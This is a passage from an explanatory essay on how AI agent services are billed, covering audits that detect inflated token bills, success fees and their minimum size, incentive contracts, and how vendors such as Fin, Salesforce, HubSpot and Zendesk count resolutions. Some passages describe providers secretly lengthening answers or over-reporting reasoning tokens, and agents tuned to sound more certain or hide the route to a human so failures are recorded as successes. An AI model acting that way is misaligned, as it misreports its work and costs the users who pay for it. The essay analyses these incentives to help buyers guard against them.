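The test identified simulated dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. An auditor can also run it on old bills, so a provider cannot escape detection by becoming honest once an audit begins. But for a proprietary model, the provider or a regulator would have to grant the auditor access.

Auditing hidden reasoning requires more cooperation from the provider. In *CoIn*, a system by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), the provider turns each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint and sends the auditor a code that commits the provider to the whole set. The customer picks a random sample of the tokens. Without reading the full text, the auditor checks that the sampled fingerprints match the code and that the reasoning they represent is relevant to the answer. In tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills,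 but only about 40% when fabricated tokens made up a tenth of the total.

Even so, *Token Inflation* (2026) reports that such audits, including CoIn and a statistical test of visible tokens, can miss large overcharges when the provider controls the evidence.

### Whether sellers act on the incentive

These papers show that providers could profit from overcharging, but not that any named provider does so. A provider that falsified its bills would break its own terms of service and risk its reputation, and a large developer could lose far more from that damage than it gained in extra revenue. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that a growing number of small providers have less reputation to lose, and that firms in other industries have cheated when the rewards were high enough.

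In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 real AI services for signs that the provider had secretly lengthened the model's answers, and found them in 7. They sent each question twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. This instruction makes much less difference if the provider has already lengthened the answers. On four open models, where they knew whether answers had been lengthened, the test detected 85.1% of lengthening cases on average and raised false alarms in fewer than 2%.

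The result does not prove that providers intended to overcharge, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one the provider made to improve them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audits, where some resellers supplied too much reasoning.

Other trades offer better evidence of how sellers behave. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge how much of it they need, often even after receiving it. Standard examples are medical treatment, car repairs and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses an expert who diagnoses a minor or major problem and then sells a cheap or expensive treatment. The expert may provide too much treatment, provide too little, or charge for the expensive treatment while providing the cheap one.

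They find that prices can remove the motive to cheat under certain conditions. If customers can verify which treatment they received, experts do best by adding the same amount to the cost of each. Customers can then see that the expert has no reason to favour either treatment, so they are willing to pay more. If customers cannot verify the treatment but can hold the expert liable when it fails, a single price for both works, because the expert chooses the cheapest treatment that solves the problem. Both results assume that customers are alike and that they stay with the expert who made the diagnosis.

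Cost plus 50% violates the rule of equal mark-ups, since it adds 25 cents to the cheap run and $3 to the excessive one. If the provider instead charged cost plus $1 per task, it would earn $1 from every run and lose nothing by choosing the careful one. But the user would need to verify the cost, because a provider that exaggerated it could keep the difference.

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, tested whether sellers exploit ignorance of this kind. Their assistants took 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere who made it clear that they did not know the city, or as foreigners. The foreigners spoke English, which suggested that they did not know the fare rules either. Drivers took both groups of strangers on significantly longer detours than they took locals. Passengers who seemed not to know the fare rules were about 15 percentage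 points more likely to get a manipulated bill, such as one with a surcharge that did not apply. Whether passengers looked rich or poor made no difference.

The drivers thus chose how to cheat based on what the passenger did not know. Like the foreign passenger, a user of an AI agent often cannot judge how much work a task needs or whether the count on the bill is right.

*How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which 42 medical students acted as doctors and chose how many services, from 0 to 10, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. Twenty students received a fee for each service, and 22 received a fixed sum per patient. The better the treatment suited the patients, the more money went to a charity that treats real people with eye disease.

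On average, students provided 6.6 services per patient if they were paid per service and 4.4 if they were paid a fixed sum. Many patients received too many services under payment per service, and many received too few under the fixed sum. Most students gave weight to the patients' benefit rather than simply maximising their own income. Patients who needed little care did better under the fixed sum, and those who needed a lot did better under payment per service.

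The two experiments show that people respond to these incentives, but not fully. A provider of AI agents may respond more or less strongly than a taxi driver. The provider sets the amount of computation once for a very large number of tasks, so a small excess on each task is more profitable, but auditors also have more data.

### Objections to billing by the action

Usage-based bills can be hard to predict even when the provider is honest. In *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents*, a September 2026 opinion piece from the Agentic AI Foundation, Yaron Schneider argues that per-action billing suits basic cloud services, where a programmer can read the code and count the actions in advance. But an agent may call one tool on one run and fifteen on the next. The software around it also saves its progress, retries failed steps and resumes after interruptions, and the customer can be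 billed for each of these actions without having requested it.

Failures make this worse. If another company's server goes down and the agent has to repeat several steps, the customer pays more for the same task. The customer also pays for tasks that fail altogether. In the $20 example, a careful run costs $3 whether or not it succeeds.

Schneider prefers charging for each execution, meaning the whole run from request to result, with higher prices for long or complicated runs. This would make bills easier to understand, but it would not solve the incentive problem. A uniform price works like a flat fee once the run has begun, and a price that rises with the length of the run again gives the provider a reason to prolong it.

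### The case for usage-based fees

The main advantage of a usage-based fee is that it covers unforeseeable costs. A provider that charges a flat fee per task must either set it high enough to cover the hardest tasks or cut those tasks short. With a usage-based fee, the provider can keep working on a hard task without losing money, and users with easy tasks do not subsidise users with hard ones. The overnight programming jobs in Feng and Stiller's calculations are one case where the extra work can be worthwhile.

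Users can also restrain the provider by setting the amount of work themselves. In the model by Gundogan and colleagues, a user who controls the reasoning budget keeps adding tokens until the accuracy gained from the next one is worth less than its price and the added wait. A provider that wants to sell more reasoning then has to lower its price or make the reasoning more useful. But Gundogan and colleagues assume that users know how much accuracy each extra token adds, which buyers of a credence good do not know. Programmers who run the same kind of task every day can learn this by experiment, but someone who asks an agent to research a medical question once cannot.

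Competition protects customers better if they compare the total they pay for each successful task. In the $20 example, the excessive run leaves the user with $9.20, so a rival that offers a gain of $10 would make that run unprofitable, and the provider would have to switch to the careful one to keep the customer. Comparing prices per token could have the opposite effect. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can advertise a lower price per token and recover the difference by reporting more tokens than it used. A provider that does too much can recover the difference without false reports, because it actually uses more tokens.

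A provider that charges by usage may give up the extra revenue from heavier use to keep customers. Anthropic accepted less revenue from customers who paid per token when it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

Finally, users can cap what they spend. In the $20 example, a per-task cap of at least $3 but less than $9 rules out the excessive run and still covers the careful one. A user who guesses wrong and sets the cap at $2 gets the cheap run.

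## Payment for success: how large it must be and why

Under a success fee, as under a flat fee, the provider pays for wasted computation. But it also loses income if it saves money by taking less care and the task fails. Whether this loss outweighs the saving depends on the size of the fee. Suppose for simplicity that the user and the provider agree on which tasks succeeded.

### The minimum fee

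In the $20 example, a careful run costs $2 and succeeds 90% of the time, against 50 cents and 60% for a cheap run. With a success fee of *b*, the provider earns 0.9*b* − 2 on average from a careful run and 0.6*b* − 0.5 from a cheap one. It chooses the careful run if

0.9*b* − 2 ≥ 0.6*b* − 0.5.

This simplifies to 0.3*b* ≥ 1.5, so the fee must be at least $5.

| Success fee | Provider's profit from a cheap run | Provider's profit from a careful run | Provider's choice | User's average gain |
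|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.10 | −$1.10 | Cheap | $11.40 |
| $3 | $1.30 | $0.70 | Cheap | $10.20 |
| $5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | Careful | $13.50 |
| $10 | $5.50 | $7.00 | Careful | $9.00 |

At a fee of exactly $5, both runs are equally profitable for the provider, and one more cent would break the tie. The user pays the fee 90% of the time and nets $13.50 on average. The provider would choose the excessive run only if the fee were above $400.

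The fee must make a careful run at least as profitable for the provider as a cheap one, not just cover the provider's costs. At $2.22 per success, a careful run breaks even, but a cheap run earns 83 cents. A user who bargains the fee down from $5 to $3 therefore ends up worse off. Setting the fee slightly too high costs the user much less than setting it slightly too low. A fee of $5.10 costs the user 9 cents more than necessary, while a fee of $4.90 leads to cheap runs and costs the user $4.44. Dütting and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why a payer can find a good simple fee by trial and error.

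In general, if a careful run costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a cheap run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, the minimum fee is

*b* = (*C* − *c*) / (*p* − *q*).

The payment for success must be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by the increase in the success rate that care brings. The same threshold applied under a flat fee, but to the future profit the provider would lose after a failure. The payment has to be large when carelessness saves the provider a lot or rarely affects the result.

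The formula also shows how much extra cost a given fee can cover. At Fin's price of $0.99 per resolution, a model that resolved two more conversations in every hundred would bring in about 2 cents more per conversation, so the company would profit only if the model's extra cost per conversation were less than that. If each resolution is worth $5 to a shop, the shop and the company together would gain from spending up to 10 cents more per conversation.

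When several providers work on one task, Dütting and colleagues show that each needs a payment equal to its own cost divided by how much its work raises the chance of success. Suppose a second agent checks the first agent's code at a cost of 50 cents and raises the success rate from 85% to 90%. Its provider needs $10 per success, half the value of the task, because skipping the check would be hard to notice when it changes the outcome only 5% of the time.

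Telling the agent about the incentive seems to do little. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks and found that prompts worded as incentives had no detectable effect on success.

### Why the provider earns more than its costs

At the minimum fee, the provider earns $2.50 above its costs on each task. The user cannot bargain this surplus away, because the provider could also earn $2.50 from cheap runs and would choose them if careful runs earned less. Competition does not remove the surplus either, because a rival that charged $4 per success would earn more from cheap runs than from careful ones, and users who understood this would not switch.

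The surplus exists because the provider's liability is limited. The provider's choice depends only on the $5 difference between what it receives for a success and for a failure. If it received $2.50 for each success and owed $2.50 for each failure, the difference would be the same, but the average payment would be only $2, the cost of a careful run. Since limited liability rules out payments from the provider, the success fee must be the full $5.

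In the $20 example, the surplus only moves money from the user to the provider, and the joint gain is still $16. In other cases, it can lead the user to choose worse work. Suppose cheap runs succeeded 80% of the time. The minimum fee for careful runs would then be $15, which would leave the user $4.50. The user could instead pay just enough to cover cheap runs and keep $15.50. Careful runs would still produce a joint gain 50 cents larger, but the user would have no reason to pay for them.

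### What the payment should depend on

Bengt Holmström published the informativeness principle in 1979. *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) summarises it as the rule that a contract should use any evidence that is informative about the working party's choice of action, and leave out any that is not.

In the original argument, workers who dislike risk want extra pay when luck affects their income, and VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that better information reduces this premium. Better information can also reduce the surplus that the provider gets from limited liability. Suppose a log that the provider cannot falsify shows a thorough final check in 80% of careful runs and 20% of cheap ones, whether or not the task succeeds. If the user pays only when the task succeeds and the log shows the check, a careful run earns the fee 72% of the time and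 a cheap run 12%. A fee of $2.78 then just covers the cost of careful runs and makes cheap runs unprofitable, so the provider earns no surplus and the user keeps the entire $16.

Contracts should also adjust pay for events that affect everyone. According to VoxEU, chief executives' bonuses often don't depend on how rival firms performed, although a rise in the oil price helps nearly every oil company. Similarly, if an online shop's website is down for a day, purchasing agents will fail there however careful they are. A user could send a sample of the tasks to a rival provider's agent to find out whether they were unusually hard.

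A fee can combine several pieces of evidence by giving each its own weight. Marginal Revolution's *The Performance Pay Nobel* (2016) describes a wage with a base sum, an amount per unit of output, and an amount per unit of another signal of effort.

### Risk against incentives

Performance measures are imperfect, so pay that depends on them exposes the worker to risk. Stronger incentives encourage more effort but also impose more risk on a risk-averse worker, a trade-off Holmström (2018) describes in his Nobel lecture.

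Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this trade-off in 1987 and found that the best contract is linear if the worker has exponential utility. A linear contract pays a base sum plus a constant share of the measured result. Exponential utility is a kind of risk aversion in which a person dislikes a given gamble equally whether they are rich or poor. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) gives a short account of the 1987 result.

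A linear contract is attractive because it pays the same amount for each success, which gives the provider the same reason to be careful on every task. A provider offered a bonus for completing 90 of 100 tasks could relax once it had reached 90, or once it could no longer reach it.

In the simplest version of the model, the result equals the provider's effort *e* plus random noise with variance σ². Effort costs the provider ½*ke*², so each additional unit costs more than the last. The provider receives a fixed sum plus a share β of the result, and it raises its effort until *ke* = β, which gives *e* = β/*k*. Its dislike of risk has the same effect as a cost of ½*r*β²σ², where *r* measures how risk-averse it is. The joint gain is then

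β/*k* − β²/(2*k*) − ½*r*β²σ²,

and it is largest when

β = 1 / (1 + *rk*σ²).

The provider's share should therefore be smaller when the provider is more risk-averse, when the measure is noisier, or when effort is harder to increase. If the provider does not mind risk at all (*r* is zero), its share should be 100%, as if it had bought the task from the user in advance. Holmström compares this arrangement to renting.

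A provider with thousands of independent tasks faces little risk. If the fee is $5 and the success rate is 90%, its average profit per task is $2.50, and its income per task has a standard deviation of $1.50. Over 10,000 tasks, its expected profit is $25,000, with a standard deviation of $150.

But tasks that depend on the same model are not independent, and a correlation of just 0.01 between any two outcomes raises the standard deviation from $150 to about $1,500. A bad update could do far more damage. If it cut the success rate to 30% on all 10,000 tasks, the provider would collect $15,000 and spend $20,000 on careful runs. A seller that rents its model from another firm would still have to pay for every token.

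The provider should still bear most of this risk, because it decides when to install an update and how thoroughly to test it, and a failure across all tasks is evidence of how well it made those decisions. With a large provider, then, the user's main extra cost under a success fee is probably the surplus the provider earns from limited liability. A start-up with little cash may also need compensation for bearing the risk.

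### The case for simple contracts

For a task that either succeeds or fails, a success fee is linear because it equals a fixed share of the value produced. If success is worth $20, a $5 fee is a quarter of that value. More complicated contracts become possible when results vary in quality.

In Dütting and colleagues' example, the result is worth either 1 or 7. Paying 3 only for the better result leaves the payer 3.5 on average, while the best linear contract, which gives the worker half of the value, leaves the payer 3. But the more profitable contract relies on the payer knowing every option the worker has. Suppose the worker also has a costless shortcut that produces the result worth 7 slightly more than one time in six, and otherwise produces nothing. Under the more profitable contract, the worker would take the shortcut, and the payer's gain would fall to about 0.7. Under the linear contract,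 the worker would earn about 0.6 from the shortcut and 1 from honest effort, so the worker would still choose honest effort and the payer would still gain 3.

Gabriel Carroll proved a general version of this argument in 2015. As Dütting and colleagues explain, he assumed that the payer knows only some of the worker's options. If the payer judges each contract by the worst outcome that the unknown options could cause, a linear contract is best.

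The $20 example shows where the protection comes from. Suppose the user knows about the careful run but not what else the provider could do, and offers a share α of the value. The provider can earn 18α − 2 from careful runs, so it will choose another option only if that option pays at least as well. Its share of the value must then be at least 18α − 2, which means that the value itself is at least 18 − 2/α. The user keeps the rest of the value and therefore gains at least

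(1 − α)(18 − 2/α).

This minimum is highest, at an average of $8 for the user, when the share is one third, or $6.67 per success. A fee of $5 guarantees an average of $7.50.

Carroll's assumption suits AI agents, because a provider can change the model, the instructions, the amount of reasoning or the number of checks, and no user could list every combination. But protecting against the worst case can reduce the user's gain. If cheap, careful and excessive runs are the only options, the user gains $12 with a fee of $6.67 and $13.50 with a fee of $5. Dütting and colleagues also cite a proof that when the worker has *n* options, the best complicated contract can be worth up to *n* times as much to the payer as the best linear one.

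### When the provider chooses both the model and the effort

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a linear contract with a provider that chooses both the model and the number of tokens. They assume that accuracy rises quickly with the first useful tokens and then levels off:

*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*)).

Here *x* is the number of tokens, *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, *k* determines how quickly accuracy approaches *M*, and *e* is Euler's number. With a share α, the provider adds tokens until its share of the extra accuracy no longer covers their cost. At first, raising the share only leads the provider to use more tokens with the weaker model. If the stronger model produces the larger joint gain when each model is used as well as possible, the provider switches to it once the share reaches a certain threshold. Otherwise, no share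 up to 100% will make the provider switch.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models. On mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 could reach 82% accuracy and the 1-billion version 50%. Assuming the larger model cost four times as much per token, they calculated that a provider would switch to it at a share of 36.7%. A learning program that started without this information and chose models and token budgets by trial and error switched at 40.9%.

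Their fitted values can also be used to calculate what the hidden choice costs the user. A user who could require the larger model would offer a share of about 23%. At that share, a provider free to choose would use the smaller model, so the user has to offer about 37% to get the larger one. Even then, the provider spends fewer tokens on reasoning than would be best for both sides together, and accuracy is about 70% instead of 78%.

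These percentages are not a guide to real prices, because Sreenivas and Larson set the costs themselves and, for most pairs of models, chose values that would produce a switch. When they paired the small Llama model with a DeepSeek reasoning model, the stronger model used so many tokens before it produced any correct answers that no share made the switch worthwhile.

### Payment as a test of quality

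*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) treats payment as a statistical test of whether the provider used the promised model. The test can err by passing cheap work or failing careful work. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen prove that the smallest possible top payment is the cost difference divided by one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the $20 example, the test passes 60% of cheap runs and fails 10% of careful ones, so the payment is $1.50 / (1 − 0.7) = $5, as before.

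Harder tasks do not necessarily need higher payments. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen calculated contracts for three sizes of the CodeLlama model on two sets of programming problems. The easier set required the higher payment because the largest model's lead was smaller and the test could not distinguish the models as well. On both sets, the payment rose by about 15% when users did not know the provider's costs but could put an upper limit on the difference.

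The same approach works for graded results. In a test using conversations that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest average payment rewarded only the highest-scoring answers. It cost $4.19 per million tokens, compared with $4.73 for a contract designed to keep the largest payment small. But its payments had three times the standard deviation, which matters more to a small provider than to one with many customers.

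The results of a batch of tasks distinguish careful runs from cheap ones more accurately than the result of a single task. Suppose the user of the $20 agent pays a single sum for 100 tasks if at least 75 succeed. Careful runs almost always meet this threshold, while cheap runs meet it in about one batch in a thousand. A payment just above $200 covers the cost of careful runs and makes a batch of only cheap runs unprofitable. At $5 per success, the user would pay $450 on average for the same 100 tasks.

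But the provider could mix the two. Using careful runs on 70 tasks and cheap ones on the other 30 would save it $45 and still reach 75 successes about 96% of the time. A fee for each success costs the user more, but the provider then loses a fee whenever a task fails, so it can't safely cut effort on some of them.

### When a costly check is worthwhile

Finding out whether a task succeeded can be expensive. With a $5 fee, the user nets $13.50 before paying for any checks. If the same user paid a flat 50 cents per task and checked nothing, they would get cheap runs and net $11.50. Checking every task is therefore worthwhile only if each check costs less than $2.

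Under an adaptive contract, the principal checks an inexpensive signal first and uses it to decide whether to pay for a closer look. Saig and colleagues tested such contracts on data from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with judgments of different models' answers. The inexpensive signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The costly check was a human comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answer. An answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's was worth $2 to the user.

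Under the best contract, the user paid $0.47 for a short answer that won the comparison and $0.03 for any long answer, without checking the long ones. This gave the provider a reason to use the most expensive of the three available models, and the user gained $1.00 per task on average, 14% more than under the best scheme that did not adapt. The three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o, are now old. GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, but with other models, length could be useless as a signal or mean the opposite.

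In a second case, six newer OpenAI models fixed software bugs. The user saw the results of two tests and could then pay for eight more. Under the best contract, the user ordered the extra tests after two passes if tests were cheap, after two failures if they cost more, and not at all above a certain cost.

In theory, a user could cut the cost of checking to almost nothing by randomly checking fewer and fewer tasks and promising more for each success found. A user who checked one task in a hundred could pay $500 for each success found, which gives the provider the same average income as $5 for every success. But no real user could pay the enormous sums this would eventually require, and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse. Saig and colleagues show that the problem disappears if a check can only lower the payment, or if users cannot commit in advance to how often they will check.

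### Users who can leave at any time

The $5 minimum assumes that the number of tasks does not depend on how they turn out. But users can cancel a subscription or stop sending requests at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can make simple contracts fail.

Consider a user who has one problem to solve and keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. In Mahmood's model, such users lead a subscription provider to choose the model with the lower cost per success. An ordinary success fee does not change this, because the provider collects exactly one fee, however many attempts it takes. With the $20 agent, cheap runs earn $1.39 more per solved problem whatever the fee. In general, the provider prefers cheap runs if

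*p* × *c* < *q* × *C*.

In the $20 example, 0.9 × $0.50 is $0.45 and 0.6 × $2 is $1.20, so the condition holds.

Velasevic and colleagues compared two models using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, on 50 software bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 fixed 61% of the bugs at a total cost of $27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 50% for $8.05. Opus therefore fixed 1.22 times as many bugs at about 3.36 times the cost, so a provider paid once per solved problem would choose the weaker model. Su found a similar imbalance on the hardest group of tasks, where more computation raised success from 60% to 100% but cost 4.8 times as much.

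However, the condition does not hold for every pair of models. The same leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its high reasoning setting with 72% success for $9.28, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its high setting with 54% for $7.78. Sonnet 4.5 costs about 26 cents per solved bug and 3.7 Sonnet about 29 cents, so an ordinary success fee rewards the better model even if users stop at the first success. The models in both comparisons are now well behind the best available.

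The provider's preference for cheap runs is not always bad for the user. If failed attempts cost the user nothing, repeating cheap runs is the least expensive way to solve the problem. For each solved problem in the $20 example, careful runs cost $1.39 more but avoid 0.56 failures, so they are better for the two sides combined only if each failure costs the user more than about $2.50. A programmer with automatic tests might lose less than that, while a shop that gives a customer a wrong answer could lose much more.

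If the user instead leaves after the first failure, the minimum ordinary success fee falls from $5 to $2.50. Careful runs then keep the user for ten tasks on average and cheap runs for two and a half, so the provider has more future income to lose. But a contract that pays one large sum only if every task succeeds doesn't work with this user. The relationship always ends with a failure, so the provider never receives the bonus and has no reason to pay for careful runs.

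Since the provider may not know when a user will leave, Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that makes careful work more profitable under every possible rule for stopping. Their solution keeps a running score of how well the results fit each type of run. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the score is

*M* = (*q*/*p*)^*s* × ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))^*f*.

The score *M* is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed results with cheap runs divided by their probability with careful ones. When the user leaves, the provider receives a fixed sum if *M* is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. In the $20 example, each success multiplies the score by two thirds and each failure multiplies it by four. After one failure and three successes, the score is about 1.19, so the provider would get nothing if the user left then. A fourth success would lower it to about 0.79, and the provider would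 get the full sum.

If the user stops at the first success, this contract pays the provider only when the first attempt succeeds. Careful runs succeed 90% of the time and cheap ones 60%, so the provider again has a reason to be careful. The fixed sum must be large enough for the least favourable stopping rule, so it is larger than it would need to be in a contract with a known end date.

An honest provider can lose its payment through bad luck, but the contract can reduce this risk by allowing a higher score. If the contract pays whenever *M* is at most 20, an honest provider will lose its payment no more than 5% of the time, whatever the stopping rule. In the example, the provider could then start with two failures and still be paid. The fixed sum has to be larger, however, because cheap runs will also pass more often.

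The contract also requires the user to know how often each type of run succeeds. Velasevic and colleagues propose another score that needs only the success rate the provider has promised and a setting for how much each result changes the score. With the right setting, it matches the original score exactly, and in their tests small errors in the setting raised the payment only slightly. Calculating the required payment still takes the costs and success rates of both types of run.

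Velasevic and colleagues' contract minimizes the largest possible payment, but the payment does not depend on how long the user stays. If the user of the $20 agent might stay for up to 100 tasks, the fixed sum must be at least $150 to outweigh the savings from cheap runs, and a user who left after one successful task would owe all of it. They suggest that refunds could turn the single payment into monthly or per-use charges. They also assume that the client can dictate the terms, alone or together with others.

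## Who decides that the task succeeded

The $5 minimum fee assumes that the user and the provider agree on which tasks succeeded. In most current contracts, the provider's own system decides this under rules the provider wrote.

When a shopper asks Fin for a refund, a fee could depend on four things. Activity is the work the agent does, such as generating tokens or looking up records. Output is what it produces, such as a reply or an instruction to return the money. Recorded success is an outcome that passes the contract's test, such as the shopper not asking for more help. The shop's real benefit is that the shopper gets the right refund and remains a customer, without staff spending time on the request. A shop that agrees to a success fee wants this benefit, but the fee depends on recorded success.

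Salesforce sells agents on its Agentforce platform in three of these ways. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, customers can pay by activity, at a rate that works out at 10 cents per action. They can also pay $2 per conversation, whatever the outcome. For the Help Agent, a ready-made service agent, they pay $2 per resolution. Salesforce reports that Agentforce resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. At that resolution rate, $2 per resolution averages $1.40 per conversation.

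On 14 April 2026, HubSpot, which sells marketing and service software, changed the price of its customer-service agent from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per conversation recorded as resolved. HubSpot says the agent resolves 65% of conversations, so the average charge per conversation fell to about 33 cents.

### When the customer falls silent

Most customers stop writing without telling a support agent whether it helped, so each seller needs a rule for how to interpret their silence. In CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, the consultant Bill Staikos asks who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up, reopens the issue, escalates later or leaves unhappy.

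Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains who decides whether a task succeeded under Fin's rules, and HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* does the same for HubSpot. Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, introduced its current rules on 18 May 2026. The table also includes the rules for the Help Agent, as Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explained them to Martin.

| Agent | Price per resolution | Silence after an answer | What prevents the charge |
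|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Counts as success | A request for more help, or a later return to the same conversation |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | Counts as success after two hours in messaging or ten minutes by phone | Explicitly negative final feedback, or a handover to a person without positive feedback |
| HubSpot customer agent | $0.50 | Counts as success after 72 hours if the agent shared a source or performed an action | The visitor asks for a person, or triggers a handover rule, within 72 hours |
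| Zendesk AI agents | On request | Counts as success after 72 hours if a language model judges the request resolved | A request for more help, or a failed check |

Fin's price per resolution is the same inside another company's helpdesk, but Fin then requires 24 hours without a customer reply and a base plan of $49 a month, which includes 50 resolutions.

The shop usually pays a fee when a customer gives up in frustration. Sher confirms that the fee applies unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation over to a person. The shop pays nothing if the customer goes silent after a clarifying question, because Fin has not yet answered anything. But it does pay if a customer asks for a person, Fin first requests some details, and the customer never supplies them.

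Salesforce announced that it would charge nothing if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's rules, the customer has to say they are unhappy. If they close the browser tab after at least two turns and go to a competitor, the conversation counts as a success, because Salesforce sees only what happens in it.

The rules differ most when the customer comes back. Fin deducts the charge, even in a later billing period, if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. HubSpot finalizes the conversation's status after 72 hours, and a later complaint or transfer request does not change it. If the customer replies in an email thread after those 72 hours, the conversation reopens and a further resolution costs another 50 cents.

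Of the four, only Zendesk requires a conversation to pass a check as well as end in silence. Conversations that fail the check become "contained" resolutions, which are free. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the success rate on businesses' dashboards now includes these free resolutions, so it is higher than the rate they pay for. Atlassian, which makes work management software, also has a language model judge each conversation, according to its *About customer service agent resolutions*.

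Larger customers can negotiate what counts as success. According to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, the company agrees on criteria with each client in advance and usually doesn't charge for escalated cases. When an agent only greets and routes customers, Sierra may charge per conversation instead. OpenAI's option to pay on completion, which The Information reported in August 2026, probably also depends on negotiated criteria.

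Shops can inspect their bills but have less power to contest them. Fin shows them every conversation it charged for. Zendesk also gives its reason for classifying each conversation as it did and keeps the underlying data for up to two years. Raje says Salesforce can provide transcripts in a dispute to verify that it applied the rules correctly. These records help a shop whose bill breaks the rules, but not one whose customer received a wrong answer and left without replying, because the rules count that as a success.

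Public evidence on how often this happens is scarce. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Fin's user forum, bosbeest (2025) described 40 support tickets involving Fin. Fin had marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved 9 of them. By that count, Fin solved 7 tickets and failed on 33, and it marked 27% of the failures as resolved. This is one dissatisfied customer's count from May 2025, before Apex. The shop may not have paid for all nine, since Fin had just stopped charging when the shop's customers wrote back.

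### What recording errors cost

If the seller's system in the $20 example records half of all failures as successes, the recorded success rate rises from 90% to 95% for careful runs and from 60% to 80% for cheap ones. Careful work then raises the provider's chance of payment by only 15 percentage points instead of 30, so the fee needed to cover its extra cost of $1.50 doubles to $10.

| Failures recorded as successes | Recorded rate, cheap run | Recorded rate, careful run | Minimum fee | User's average gain at that fee |
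|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | $5.00 | $13.50 |
| One quarter | 70% | 92.5% | $6.67 | $11.83 |
| One half | 80% | 95% | $10.00 | $8.50 |
| Three quarters | 90% | 97.5% | $20.00 | −$1.50 |

At a fee of $10, the user pays $9.50 on average for work worth $18 and nets $8.50. The user could net $11.50 by buying cheap runs at cost, for a flat 50 cents. Once the system records more than about 29% of failures as successes, the user is better off buying cheap runs, even though careful work still produces the larger joint gain.

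If the fee stays at $5 and half of all failures pass as successes, the provider earns $3.50 from a cheap run and $2.75 from a careful one, so it chooses the cheap run. The user nets $8, but the bill alone would show them a success rate of 80%, and they might be fairly satisfied.

Errors in the other direction have a different effect. If the system misses one success in ten, the recorded rates fall to 54% and 81%, and the minimum fee rises to $5.56. But the user pays that fee less often and still nets $13.50. In general, if *h* is the share of failures recorded as successes and *g* the share of successes recorded as failures, the minimum fee is

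*b* = $5 / (1 − *g* − *h*).

A second check can therefore be worth having even if it makes mistakes. Suppose checking only for silence lets half of all failures through, and a language model reviewing the conversations catches 60% of those but also rejects 10% of real successes. Then *h* is 20% and *g* is 10%. The minimum fee falls from $10 to $7.14, and the user nets $12.07. A seller that runs the check itself, as Zendesk does, earns more if the reviewer is lenient, so the shop would want to read a sample of the conversations that passed.

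The provider may also be able to influence *h*. At a fee of $10, with half of the failures passing, both kinds of run earn it $7.50. If it could make three quarters of the failures pass, for instance by having the agent sound more certain or making the button for reaching a human harder to find, a cheap run would earn $8.50 before the cost of the change. Cheap runs would then be more profitable than careful ones if the change cost less than $1 per task.

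### Effort that nobody measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why a stronger incentive can make the result worse. Suppose a worker divides effort between work the payer can measure, *e*₁, and work the payer cannot, *e*₂. The burden on the worker depends only on the total, *e*₁ + *e*₂. Most people do not mind a certain amount of work, so for a fixed wage the worker will do that amount and divide it as the payer asks.

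Now the payer adds a bonus of β for each unit of measured effort, *e*₁. Unmeasured effort is equally hard for the worker but earns no bonus, so the worker moves all effort to the measured task, however small β is. If the result is worthless without some unmeasured effort, the best bonus is zero. Where the two kinds of effort compete less directly, the bonus draws away only part of the unmeasured effort, and a small bonus may still be worthwhile. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend less time on whatever the test leaves out.

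The argument only partly applies to providers of AI agents. A teacher has limited hours, but a provider can buy more computation, so checking facts need not slow its answers. A better model may improve both accuracy and speed. The argument is strongest where a single decision can raise the recorded success rate while lowering the quality of the service, such as the decision whether to hand a conversation to a person.

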